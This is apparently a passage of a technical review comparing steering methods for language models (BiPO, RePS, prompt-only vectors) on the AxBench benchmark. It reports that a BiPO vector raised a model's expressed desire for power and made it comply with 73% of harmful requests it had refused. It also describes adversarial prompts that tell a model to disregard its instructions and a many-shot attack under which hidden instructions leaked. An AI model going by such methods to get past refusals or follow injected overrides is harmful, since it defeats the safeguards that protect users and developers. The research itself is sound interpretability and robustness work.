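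BiPO trains the vector on pairs of complete answers instead. Let x be the instruction, y_c the answer with the wanted behaviour or concept, y the other answer and v the vector. Each update draws a sign d, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and adds dv to the hidden representations. The loss is

Δ = log [p(y_c | x, dv) / p(y_c | x)] − log [p(y | x, dv) / p(y | x)]

loss = −log σ(dβΔ)

The first logarithm measures how much the edit raises the probability of y_c compared with the unedited model, which serves as the reference. The second does the same for y. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and it approaches 1 as dβΔ grows, which brings the loss toward zero. The constant β sets how quickly that happens, and Wu and colleagues used 0.1. When d is −1, the edit subtracts the vector, and the loss falls as the probability of y rises relative to that of y_c.

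Cao and colleagues tested BiPO mainly on a model's stated attitudes. GPT-4 rated Llama-2's answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they expressed a desire for power. The average rating was 1.67 without a vector, 2.38 with the BiPO vector added and 1.2 with it subtracted. In a safety test, the model refused every harmful request without a vector but answered 73% of them with another BiPO vector added. The two kinds of computed vector had no effect. Subtracting the BiPO vector reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 16% to zero.

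AxBench requires less natural answers. A chat model might plausibly accept or decline a position of power, but it would almost never explain fixed assets through biochemistry. This is a problem for BiPO because it measures improvement over the unedited reference model, and even a large improvement can leave an unlikely answer very unlikely. Suppose the reference model gives the ordinary answer a log-probability of −60 and the biochemical one −200. A vector that changes these to −70 and −170 narrows the gap by 40, so βΔ is 4 and the loss is only 0.018. Training has almost nothing left to correct, yet the ordinary answer is still e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the biochemical one.

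### The two halves of the RePS loss

Wu and colleagues argue that a steered model shouldn't have to stay close to the original, because the original gives the wanted answers low probability. RePS therefore compares the two answers' probabilities under the edited model alone, as in SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model.

One half of the loss applies when steering is on:

Δ_on = (β_on / |y_c|) log p(y_c | x, steered) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x, steered)

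β_on = max(log p(y | x) − log p(y_c | x), 1)

Dividing by the answer lengths |y_c| and |y| gives an average per token, so a long answer isn't penalized just for having more tokens. The weight β_on is large when the unedited model assigns the concept answer a much lower probability than the ordinary one, and it never falls below 1. RePS is "reference-free" only in the sense that the original model's probabilities no longer set the baseline, since they still determine the weights.

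In the example above, β_on is −60 + 200 = 140. If both answers have 100 tokens and the steered model gives them average log-probabilities of −1.5 and −1, then Δ_on is 140 × (−1.5) + 1 = −209. For such a negative number, −log σ(Δ_on) is practically equal to −Δ_on, or

140 × (average loss on y_c) − (average loss on y)

The first part is the language-modelling loss on the concept answer, multiplied by 140. If training follows the printed formula, RePS is therefore close to language modelling on very unlikely answers, plus a small push away from the ordinary answer. The contrast between the answers matters more when their original probabilities are closer.

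The other half of the loss trains suppression, with the two answers swapped:

Δ_off = (β_off / |y|) log p(y | x, removed) − (1 / |y_c|) log p(y_c | x, removed)

β_off = max(log p(y_c | x) − log p(y | x), 1)

Here β_off is usually 1, because the original model already prefers the ordinary answer. "Removed" means that the edit deletes the part of the hidden representation that points along v:

h becomes h − (max(0, h · v) / |v|²) v

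If h = (3, 1) and v = (2, 0), the dot product is 6 and |v|² is 4, so the edit subtracts 1.5v from h and leaves (0, 1). If h = (−3, 1), the dot product is negative and the edit leaves h unchanged.

BiPO's suppression subtracts the vector, which makes sense when a behaviour has an opposite, such as declining power. Biochemistry has no opposite for the model to write about, so removing the direction is a more natural target. The full RePS loss is

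loss = −log σ(Δ_on) − log σ(Δ_off)

and the same v appears in both halves. For LoReFT and LoRA, which have no single direction to remove, RePS trains suppression with negative steering factors instead.

### Three losses on three forms of edit

Wu and colleagues trained each form of edit with each loss on AxBench's full concept lists for the Gemma-2 models, and on 100 concepts for Gemma-3. They left BiPO out of the Gemma-3 tests because it had done so badly on the smaller models. The vector acts at layer 22 of the 12B Gemma-3 model and layer 24 of the 27B one.

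| Edit | Loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | none | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector | BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector | Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector | RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
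| LoRA | BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 | – | – |
| LoRA | Language modelling | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 | – | – |
| LoReFT | Language modelling | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

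The steering vector scores higher when trained with RePS than with language modelling in every setting tested. At layer 10 of the 2B model, its score rises from 0.663 to 0.756, which is higher than prompting's. At layer 20 of the 9B model, it reaches 0.892, still well below prompting's 1.075. RePS also improves LoRA by an average of 0.074 on Gemma-2, about as much as it improves the vector (0.070).

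The improvement from RePS barely carries over to LoReFT. The average gain on Gemma-2 is 0.019, and LoReFT does worse with RePS at layer 10 of the 2B model and on the 12B model. Its big improvement on the 27B model is weak evidence, because Wu and colleagues hadn't tuned LoReFT on that model. Their claim that RePS is consistently better for every type of edit is therefore too strong.

On Gemma-3, the gains for the vector and LoRA shrink to between 0.007 and 0.041. Wu and colleagues suggest that their larger hyperparameter search on these models helped all the methods. They had also switched to training instructions more like the test instructions, which may have left less for the loss to improve.

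The table's comparisons between forms of edit are much less informative than its comparisons between losses within one form. The vector has rank 1 and acts in one layer, whereas LoRA and LoReFT have rank 4 and act in four layers, and only LoReFT is limited to prompt tokens. With RePS at layer 20 of the 9B model, the vector outscores LoReFT by 0.135, but any of these differences could be the reason.

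The BiPO rows are also confounded, because Wu and colleagues trained BiPO only at a factor of 1 but sampled factors for the other two losses. For the vector, it is fairer to compare BiPO with the original language-modelling run, which also used a factor of 1. BiPO averaged 0.192, far above that run's 0.026. A BiPO vector trained with sampled factors might have done much better.

This explanation doesn't apply to LoRA and LoReFT. Both did well in the original benchmark with language modelling and a fixed factor, but with BiPO they averaged only 0.176 and 0.076. BiPO's loss is evidently a poor fit for AxBench's unlikely answers, although its vector score makes the fit look worse than it is.

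### How much of the gain comes from the RePS loss

RePS also uses more data than language modelling. Both train on the same 72 concept answers, but RePS adds an ordinary answer to each of the 72 instructions. The experiment can't show how much this extra text contributes. Wu and colleagues also tried changing the data by asking a language model to analyse failed answers and write new training examples, but the scores hardly changed.

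The hyperparameter search may slightly favour RePS. Each combination of loss and edit had the same search budget, but Wu and colleagues used only three concepts for the search, which they picked by looking at the scores of RePS-trained vectors. On the 2B model, the selected settings were 216 updates for the RePS vector and 36 for the language-modelling vector. The longer schedule was available to both, but a choice based on three concepts is noisy.

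Bao and colleagues tested this independently, including on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from a different developer. On that model, a vector trained by language modelling with sampled factors scored 0.798, and one trained with RePS scored 0.947. When they trained the factor along with the vector, RePS, the preference loss, still scored higher, but its lead fell from 0.093 to 0.033 on the 2B model, from 0.104 to 0.065 on the 9B model and from 0.149 to 0.063 on Qwen. Part of its apparent advantage may therefore come from how well each loss works when the factor is badly chosen.

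Wu and colleagues also found that, for the same concept, RePS and language modelling produce vectors with high cosine similarity, meaning that they point in nearly the same direction. This would be expected if the RePS formula mostly reduces to a weighted language-modelling loss. At excessive strength, the language-modelling vectors make the model repeat single words, while the RePS vectors still yield recognisable phrases. The language-modelling vectors are better at detecting concepts in text. Wu and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand why RePS steers better.

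The stronger steering also lowers scores on general knowledge, which Bao and colleagues measured with a shortened version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Gemma-2-9B scored 74.0% unsteered, 54.2% with a language-modelling vector on every token and 41.3% with a preference-trained one. The difference was smaller on the other two models they tested. By contrast, Cao and colleagues' BiPO vectors for attitudes changed Llama-2's MMLU accuracy by at most half a percentage point, although they also acted on every token. Meeting AxBench's odd requests evidently requires a far more disruptive edit.

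### Suppressing a concept

*On representation steering* presents reliable suppression as the main advantage of RePS over prompting. To test suppression, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each test instruction to ask for the concept, then applied the trained vector with a negative factor. The edit that removes a direction is used only in training. The suppression score replaces the judge's concept score c with 2 − c. The prompting baseline uses a system prompt, an instruction from the developer that comes before the user's request, to tell the model to avoid the concept.

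They then made the test adversarial. For 20 formatting rules, such as writing only in capital letters, the user demanded the forbidden format and told the model to disregard its other instructions. The prompt has one score per model in this test, and the table repeats that score for both layers.

| Test | Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
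| Plain request | System prompt | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Plain request | Language-modelling vector | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| Plain request | RePS vector | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Attack | System prompt | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.561 | 0.561 | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Attack | Language-modelling vector | 0.750 | 0.428 | 0.873 | 0.542 | 0.728 | 0.700 |
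| Attack | RePS vector | 0.808 | 0.557 | 0.952 | 0.518 | 0.870 | 0.734 |

Prompting does clearly better on plain requests. RePS also does slightly worse than language modelling on all four Gemma-2 sites, even though only RePS trains for suppression. The formula suggests that this is because the training instructions never request the concept, so the original model already favours the ordinary answer. In the earlier example, Δ_off starts at −0.6 + 2 = 1.4, which makes σ(Δ_off) about 0.8 before any training and leaves little for the suppression half of the loss to improve. On the Gemma-3 models, however, RePS scores about 0.1 higher than language modelling.

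Under attack, the system prompt performs worse as models grow, presumably because a model that follows instructions well also follows the attacker's. On the same rules with the 27B model, the system prompt scored 0.774 without an attack, and the attack lowered that score by 0.50. The RePS vector's score fell less than half as much, from 0.960 to 0.734.

Wu and colleagues conclude that vectors are more robust than prompts across all four models, but the result depends on the layer. At layer 20 of the 2B model and layer 31 of the 9B model, both vectors scored below the system prompt. The choice between RePS and language modelling matters less here than the choice of layer. On the 9B model, moving the RePS vector from layer 20 to layer 31 lowers its score by 0.434 points, while switching from RePS to language modelling at layer 20 lowers it by 0.079.

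A different attack fills the prompt with up to 200 examples of the model breaking the rule. On the 12B model, the RePS vector held up much better than a system prompt at the start and about as well as one placed after the user's message. With the later placement, however, the model sometimes repeated the hidden instructions in its answer. The vector worked well against emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language, but poorly against the past tense, the passive voice and double line breaks. Wu and colleagues think that unusual formats are easier to suppress because training examples that contain them differ more from the model's normal writing.

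## Changing the edited positions while the steering vector stays the same

Wu and colleagues trained steering vectors that act on every token of the prompt and the response. Bao and colleagues kept the same form of edit, replacing h with h + αv at one layer, but changed which tokens receive it. Their prompt-only steering vector usually edits four prompt tokens, two at each end as in LoReFT, and no generated tokens. It has as many trained parameters as a full-sequence vector, so parameter count can't explain a difference between the two.

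Each choice of positions needs its own training, so only the form of the vector stays the same. For the same concept, the full-sequence and prompt-only vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.25, so they pointed in quite different directions. The prompt-only vectors were also longer, with lengths of 10 to 40, while the full-sequence vectors were mostly under 10.

The right steering strength also depends on which positions are edited. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) scaled untrained vectors on a Gemma model by factors up to 50 when editing only the last prompt token, but only up to 3 when editing every token. Comparing positions at one fixed factor would mostly show which positions suit that factor.

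### Training the factor together with the vector

Bao and colleagues train the factor α by gradient descent along with v and use the trained value directly, whereas AxBench normally chooses the factor after training.

The extra number doesn't allow any new edits, since αv is itself just one vector. It only changes how training proceeds. If one update changes α by Δα and v by Δv, the edit becomes

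(α + Δα)(v + Δv) = αv + Δα v + α Δv + Δα Δv

The first term is the old edit and the other three make up the update. Bao and colleagues work out how the size of these terms changes as the model's width n grows, assuming that the entries of its hidden representations stay about the same size. The entries of all four terms should then stay about the same size too. If a term grew with n, it would overwhelm the representations of a wide model. If an update term shrank towards zero, α or v would no longer contribute properly to learning.

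The Adam optimiser changes each trained number by roughly its learning rate at every update, so the entries of Δα Δv are about η_α η_v in size, where η_α and η_v are the learning rates for α and v. This product must not change with n, so if a wider model needs half the learning rate for v, it needs twice the learning rate for α. The other terms also require that the starting values of α and v grow no faster with n than their learning rates.

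Many pairs of learning rates satisfy these conditions. Bao and colleagues make the initial entries of v proportional to 1/√n, a standard choice, and scale η_v the same way. The initial value of α and its learning rate are then proportional to √n.

Suppose α is 100, one entry of v is 0.02, and an update changes α by 10 and the entry by 0.005. The old edit in that entry is 2. The update adds 0.2 from the change in α, 0.5 from the change in v, and 0.05 from the product of the two changes. In a model four times as wide, α is 200, the entry is 0.01, and the changes are 20 and 0.0025. The old edit and all three parts of the update are the same as before.

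This reasoning comes from *LoRA+* (2024), which applied it to the two matrices in LoRA's product. Engineers can use it to adjust settings from one model width to another, but not to choose which settings to start from, so Bao and colleagues still had to search for those. Concept scores in their search were very sensitive to the settings. The best scores required α to start above √n and to have a higher learning rate than v.

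The starting value of α may matter more than training it. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt-only vector trained by language modelling used a factor learning rate of 0.1 and 72 updates, so α could move by only about 7 in total. The printed algorithm starts α at about 120, so training barely changed it, yet the vector worked well. The prompt-only vectors on the other two models had factor learning rates of 10 or 20, enough to change α completely.

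Bao and colleagues estimate that the larger search before training saves compute overall once there are more than about 55 concepts, because it removes the need to choose a factor for each one. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that training a vector takes as much compute as testing one factor.

### Two tokens at each end

To compare positions, Bao and colleagues trained vectors for ten concepts per model, with three random seeds. They used layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 32 of Qwen2.5-32B. The prompts were short, averaging 13 to 21 tokens.

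Each cell in the table gives the best overall steering score, followed by the best concept score. Bao and colleagues picked these separately from the same search, so the two numbers may come from different training settings.

| Edited tokens | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and response | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
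| First 2 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.78 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Last 2 | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.94 | 1.11 / 1.28 |
| 1 at each end | 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 1.12 | 1.10 / 1.24 |
| First 4 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last 4 | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| 2 at each end | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |
| First 8 | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.94 |
| Last 8 | 0.61 / 0.85 | 0.74 / 1.12 | 0.92 / 1.24 |
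| 4 at each end | 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 1.09 | 1.13 / 1.30 |

On the larger models, the position of the edited tokens matters even when their number stays the same. With four edited tokens on Gemma-2-9B, the overall score is 0.73 when they are at the start of the prompt, 0.77 at the end and 0.92 when split between the two. The layer, loss and parameter count are the same in all three cases. On Gemma-2-2B, however, splitting the edits scores only 0.01 higher than putting them all at the end.

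When the edits are split between the two ends, the number of edited tokens hardly matters. Editing one, two or four tokens at each end gives overall scores within 0.06 of each other on every model, and with ten concepts, differences that small could easily be noise.

Edits to the first tokens add the least of the concept, probably because they can influence the response only through attention.

Editing the whole prompt (second row of the table) doesn't edit any response tokens, yet its overall score is lower than the full-sequence score on all three models. This doesn't fit well with Bao and colleagues' explanation that the weaknesses of full-sequence vectors come from too much interference with the response. Whole-prompt editing also produces the highest concept scores, so its answers contain plenty of the concept but do worse on the other criteria. Bao and colleagues suggest that these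 edits make the model attend more to the concept and less to the request.

The advantage of prompt-only vectors therefore seems to come from editing only a few prompt tokens. Which tokens are edited may also matter. Gemma's chat format puts four fixed tokens before the user's request and five after it. Editing the first two and last two prompt tokens changes the start-of-text marker, the marker that opens the user's turn, the word "model" and a line break, but none of the user's own words.

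Editing four tokens at each end also stays within the fixed tokens, and the score barely changes. Editing the last eight tokens instead of the last four reaches the user's words, and the overall score falls on both Gemma models, from 0.69 to 0.61 and from 0.77 to 0.74. Damage to the request could explain the drop. Editing only the user's words would test this more directly, but the experiment doesn't include that condition.

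*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compared positions for applying a vector meant to make a model act more autonomously. The vector was built from a probe (a small model trained to read a trait from hidden representations) and a sparse autoencoder. Editing only generated tokens had no detectable effect. Editing only the prompt reduced how often the model asked the user for input by 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 when the vector was applied at every position. That model carries some information forward in a recurrent state, so the result may not apply to ordinary transformers.

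Editing response tokens may also do less damage than editing prompt tokens at the same strength. In the untrained-vector experiments on Gemma, the factors went up to 50 for edits to all response tokens but only to 5 for edits to all prompt tokens.

### Location and objective on AxBench

For the full benchmark, Bao and colleagues edited two tokens at each end and used 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen. Their preference objective uses only the half of the RePS loss that trains steering, not the half that trains suppression. The table gives overall steering scores. "Sampled factor" means Wu and colleagues' method of varying the factor during training and choosing one afterwards.

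| Method | Objective | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | none | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| LoReFT, original AxBench run | Language modelling | 0.701 | 0.777 | – |
| Full-sequence, sampled factor | Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Full-sequence, trained factor | Language modelling | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Prompt-only, trained factor | Language modelling | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
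| Full-sequence, sampled factor | Preference (RePS) | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Full-sequence, trained factor | Preference | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Prompt-only, trained factor | Preference | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The four kinds of vector with a trained factor make it possible to compare location and objective directly.

| Change | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-sequence to prompt-only, with language modelling | +0.022 | +0.038 | +0.130 |
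| Full-sequence to prompt-only, with the preference loss | +0.034 | +0.019 | +0.120 |
| Language modelling to preference, full-sequence | +0.033 | +0.065 | +0.063 |
| Language modelling to preference, prompt-only | +0.045 | +0.046 | +0.053 |

On the Gemma models, changing the objective helps slightly more than changing the location, but on Qwen, changing the location helps about twice as much as changing the objective. The gains seem to add up, since neither shrinks much when the other change is already in place.

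All six location gains are positive, but the four on Gemma are too small relative to the noise to support a strong claim. Scores vary between concepts with a standard deviation of nearly 0.4, so each 500-concept average has a standard error of about 0.017. Bao and colleagues also trained only one vector per concept and method.

The choice of factor adds more uncertainty. When Bao and colleagues repeated the RePS baseline on Gemma-2-9B, different random splits of the ten instructions gave scores from 0.831 to 0.906. Both the published RePS score and the score with a trained factor fall within that range, so the lower score with a trained factor is weak evidence that training the factor hurts performance on this model.

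With the best factor for all ten test instructions, the RePS vector on Qwen would have scored 1.138, higher than any prompt-only vector. This score is inflated because choosing the factor this way uses the test answers. It still suggests that prompt-only vectors do better on Qwen partly because the right strength for a full-sequence vector is hard to find.

Prompt-only vectors trained with the preference loss also beat written prompts on Qwen by 0.042, though with 100 concepts that lead could be chance. Written prompts were more consistent across concepts, and on Gemma-2-9B they led by 0.170. On Gemma-2-2B, the prompt-only vector trained by language modelling failed most often on concepts from code and mathematics. It scored zero for "end-of-comment markers in code" and "mathematical problem-solving phrases".

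### When LoReFT acts like a steering vector

The LoReFT scores in the table are from AxBench's first run. After Wu and colleagues retuned LoReFT, it scored 0.768 on the Gemma-2-2B list with language modelling, slightly above the prompt-only vector's 0.758. The vector has 2,305 trained parameters, compared with LoReFT's 73,744.

LoReFT's ability to respond to the input may not help much at these positions. In the blog post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, Bao (2026) trained a prompt-only vector and a rank-1 LoReFT edit for one AxBench concept. Their losses fell almost identically, and the directions they wrote into the hidden representations had cosine similarities above 0.96. Bao's explanation is that the fixed tokens of the chat format have nearly the same representations in every prompt, so LoReFT adds nearly the same vector each time.

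This is exactly true for the tokens before the request, because they can't attend to it, but only approximately true for the final tokens, which can. Evidence from one concept is also weak. Still, it would explain why making the edit depend on the input hardly matters here, whereas on arithmetic it helped LoReFT score about 11 points higher than a constant vector. In that experiment, the edits covered the first seven and last seven tokens, and each problem needed a different answer.

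Rank 4 may be a disadvantage with 72 training examples. Bao and colleagues found that even rank-1 representation fine-tuning could overfit on Gemma-2-2B, steering well on the training instructions but not on new ones.

Bao also trained vectors in every layer of Llama-7B to answer the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. Accuracy was 38% without training, 56% with full-sequence vectors, 63% with prompt-only vectors and 68.9% with LoRA. About 62% of the questions in BoolQ's usual test split have the answer yes, so always answering yes on that split would score almost as well as the prompt-only vectors did. Bao concludes that such vectors can probably teach an answer format but not new knowledge.

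### What steering costs in arithmetic

A full-sequence vector can damage an answer in ways that AxBench's fluency score misses. In Bao's example, the concept is video and multimedia, and the user asks about the book *The Art of Thinking Clearly*. The model writes that the book contains videos when steered with the full-sequence vector, but with the prompt-only vector it writes that people use the book as the basis for videos, which makes more sense.

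To measure the damage, Bao and colleagues tested the models on small subsets of MMLU and GSM8K while a vector pushed an unrelated concept into each answer. They used vectors for 50 concepts. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with MMLU first and GSM8K second.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0 / 79.0 | 74.0 / 93.0 | 74.0 / 97.0 |
| Written prompt | 53.7 / 61.0 | 62.1 / 88.6 | 63.8 / 93.4 |
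| Full-sequence, language modelling | 41.5 / 10.7 | 54.2 / 8.6 | 41.1 / 6.6 |
| Prompt-only, language modelling | 52.9 / 50.5 | 55.4 / 68.4 | 58.4 / 78.2 |
| Full-sequence, preference | 37.8 / 5.6 | 41.3 / 4.2 | 39.2 / 6.9 |
| Prompt-only, preference | 51.3 / 50.3 | 56.2 / 66.8 | 59.2 / 79.2 |

The unsteered models solve between 79% and 97% of GSM8K problems, but they lose most of this ability when vectors are applied to the full sequence. With the language-modelling objective, editing only the prompt recovers 39.8, 59.8 and 71.6 points on the three models. Changing the objective changes GSM8K accuracy by at most 5.1 points. The choice of edited positions matters far more than the objective for preserving arithmetic, although the two had effects of similar size on steering scores.

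The benefit is less consistent on MMLU. On Gemma-2-9B with language modelling, the prompt-only vector scored only 1.2 points higher than the full-sequence one, and both were almost 20 points below the unsteered model.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from changes in how the models answer. When steered toward concepts related to code, a model sometimes wrote a correct Python program without working out the final number, which Bao and colleagues counted as wrong on GSM8K. That can't explain most of the loss, since only about a quarter of AxBench's concepts involve code.

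A case study of attention suggests another reason. Bao and colleagues compared attention in Gemma-2-2B just after the edited layer, using one concept and one request about baking a cake. With the full-sequence vector, three of the eight heads almost stopped attending to the words of the request and attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. The prompt-only vector changed attention much less. If the same thing happened in a maths problem, the model would have trouble reading the numbers it needs for each step.

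### Did the prompt-only vectors still steer?

A vector that does nothing would preserve accuracy perfectly, so the accuracy scores need to be read alongside the steering scores for the same answers. The GSM8K prompts also test longer contexts, because they contain five worked examples and average about 1,000 tokens, of which the vector still edits only four. The table gives results for language modelling.

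| Method | Measure | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Overall | 1.029 | 1.333 | 1.472 |
| Full-sequence | Overall | 0.657 | 0.640 | 0.749 |
| Prompt-only | Overall | 0.362 | 0.489 | 1.036 |
| Full-sequence | Concept | 1.184 | 0.956 | 1.024 |
| Prompt-only | Concept | 0.330 | 0.506 | 1.016 |
| Full-sequence | Relevance | 1.089 | 1.320 | 1.185 |
| Prompt-only | Relevance | 1.936 | 1.968 | 1.912 |

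On Gemma-2-2B, the prompt-only vector mostly fails to produce the concept, so much of its advantage in accuracy may come from weaker steering. A written prompt is a better compromise, with higher accuracy (61.0% against 50.5%) and a concept score of 1.124.

The Qwen result is much stronger evidence that location affects accuracy. The two vectors add about the same amount of the concept (1.016 and 1.024), but accuracy is 78.2% with the prompt-only vector and 6.6% with the full-sequence one. The preference-trained vectors show a similar difference in accuracy, though the full-sequence one adds somewhat more of the concept.

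The weak steering on the Gemma models fits the earlier explanation that a few edited tokens lose influence when attention is spread over many others. Qwen's good score shows that this loss isn't inevitable at 1,000 tokens. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen being larger and more capable, but Qwen also comes from another developer and uses a different chat format. They acknowledge that Qwen was the only model on which prompt-only vectors were robust to longer contexts.

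### Weaker full-sequence vectors and users who object

Lowering the factor of a full-sequence vector also protects accuracy. With the vectors trained by language modelling at half strength, the three models solved 33.6%, 75.2% and 82.0% of the GSM8K problems. The two larger models solved more than they did with the prompt-only vectors.

Bao and colleagues measured how well these weakened vectors steer, but only when the user explicitly forbids the concept. They rewrote the test instructions to add this ban, then checked whether the vector could still make the model include the concept. The table gives the overall steering scores for language modelling, so a high score means the vector overrode the user.

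| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| Full-sequence | 0.590 | 0.791 | 0.914 |
| Full-sequence, 80% strength | 0.304 | 0.328 | 0.665 |
| Full-sequence, 50% strength | 0.095 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Prompt-only | 0.427 | 0.582 | 0.707 |

At half strength, the full-sequence vectors are about as easy to override as a written prompt. At 80% strength, they still steer less reliably than the prompt-only vectors, and the models solve far fewer GSM8K problems with them (16.7%, 32.4% and 32.7%). Weakening a full-sequence vector therefore doesn't give the same compromise as editing fewer tokens. The exception is MMLU on Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy is 67.2% with the 80% vector and 55.4% with the prompt-only vector.

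Full-strength full-sequence vectors remain the hardest to override. Repeating the edit at every response token probably helps, because it pushes the model towards the concept again each time the model writes a token. Bao and colleagues say that neither kind of vector fully resolves the conflict between keeping the model's abilities and resisting attacks.

Bao and colleagues also searched only the two ends of the prompt and say that other positions might work better. They left out prefix tuning, arguing that changing attention outputs usually steers less well than editing the residual stream and that a prefix weakens the original attention output. AxBench results for trained prefixes could test that argument. The experiments cover only concepts that appear in the content of an answer. The researchers expect traits such as honesty to be easier to steer, since even untrained vectors can often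 change them, but they haven't tested prompt-only vectors on such traits.

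## Reproducing a prompt's effect by editing existing tokens

A written prompt adds tokens to the context, while a prompt-only vector changes tokens already in it. Both affect the response mainly through attention. If editing an existing token could do exactly what an added token does, prompting and steering would be more alike than they appear from their AxBench scores.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that editing an existing token can reproduce a prompt's effect in one narrow setting. For a single attention head, it compares appending a prompt token p to the user's input with adding a vector r to the hidden representation of the input's last token, t. In both cases, the same later token attends to the context with the same query, and every other representation stays fixed.

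### One token doing the work of two

With the added prompt token, t and p contribute separately to the head's output, with weights a_t and a_p and values v_t and v_p. Since the output is a weighted average, one token can replace both if its weight is a_t + a_p and its value is the average of v_t and v_p, weighted by a_t and a_p.

Suppose the last token has weight 1 and value 2, the prompt token has weight 3 and value 6, and the rest of the context has a total weight of 4 and an average value of 0.5. The output is (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 8 = 2.75. Replacing the last token and the prompt token with a single token of weight 4 and value (1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 5 gives the same output, (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 5) / 8 = 2.75.

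The vector that produces this token has two parts:

r = [a_p / (a_t + a_p)] (h_p − h_t) + cz

The first part moves the representation of t towards that of p, in this example by three quarters of the distance. Values are a linear function of the representation, so this gives the right average value. But it also changes the key, so the weight is probably wrong. The vector z changes the key but not the value, so it can correct the weight, and c is chosen to make the weight exactly a_t + a_p.

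The theorem requires a direction z that changes how strongly this query attends to the token without changing the token's value. This condition is mild because, in a model of width 4,096, at least 3,968 independent directions have no effect on a head's 128-dimensional values, and only one of them has to affect the attention score.

### Why the match weakens

The vector r is built for one query, but another token's query may give p a different weight. If p's weight in the example is 1 instead of 3 and nothing else changes, the prompted output falls to (2 + 2 + 6) / 6 ≈ 1.67. The steered output stays at 2.75 if the edited token, which still has value 5, also keeps its weight of 4.

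Zhu and Zhu work out which changes to the query cause no error. With one prompt token p and one edited token t, at most two directions matter. One is the difference between the keys of p and t, which determines their relative weight. The other is the change that the edit r makes to t's key, which determines how much t's weight grows. A head with 128-dimensional queries therefore has at least 126 directions in which the query can move without causing error. When the query moves along the directions that matter, the error is at most a constant times the distance it moves.

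Each additional prompt token to imitate or position to edit can add another harmful direction. Imitating a 100-token prompt by editing one token could leave as few as 27 harmless directions. Editing more tokens with the same vector doesn't necessarily make the match more robust, because the edited tokens' weights relative to one another must also stay fixed.

Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its attention includes normalisation and position encodings, which the proof leaves out. The error was very small at the matching queries and grew as the query moved away from them. Longer prompts and more edited positions generally made the error larger.

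### One head is not a whole model

The same r affects every head in a layer. Zhu and Zhu construct a two-head example in which a suitable r exists for each head separately, but no single r works for both. Each head has to output about −0.42, but the equations require the edited token's two coordinates to be equal, and then neither output can go below about −0.28. Errors in different heads sometimes cancel when the layer combines their outputs, but not reliably.

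The edit also changes queries and representations in later layers, which the theorem holds fixed. During free generation, the prompted and steered runs can choose different words, after which they no longer share a context. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't establish that prompting and steering are equivalent across a whole model. It also doesn't provide a reusable vector, because computing r requires the prompt token's own representation and a particular query.

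### Prefix Steering

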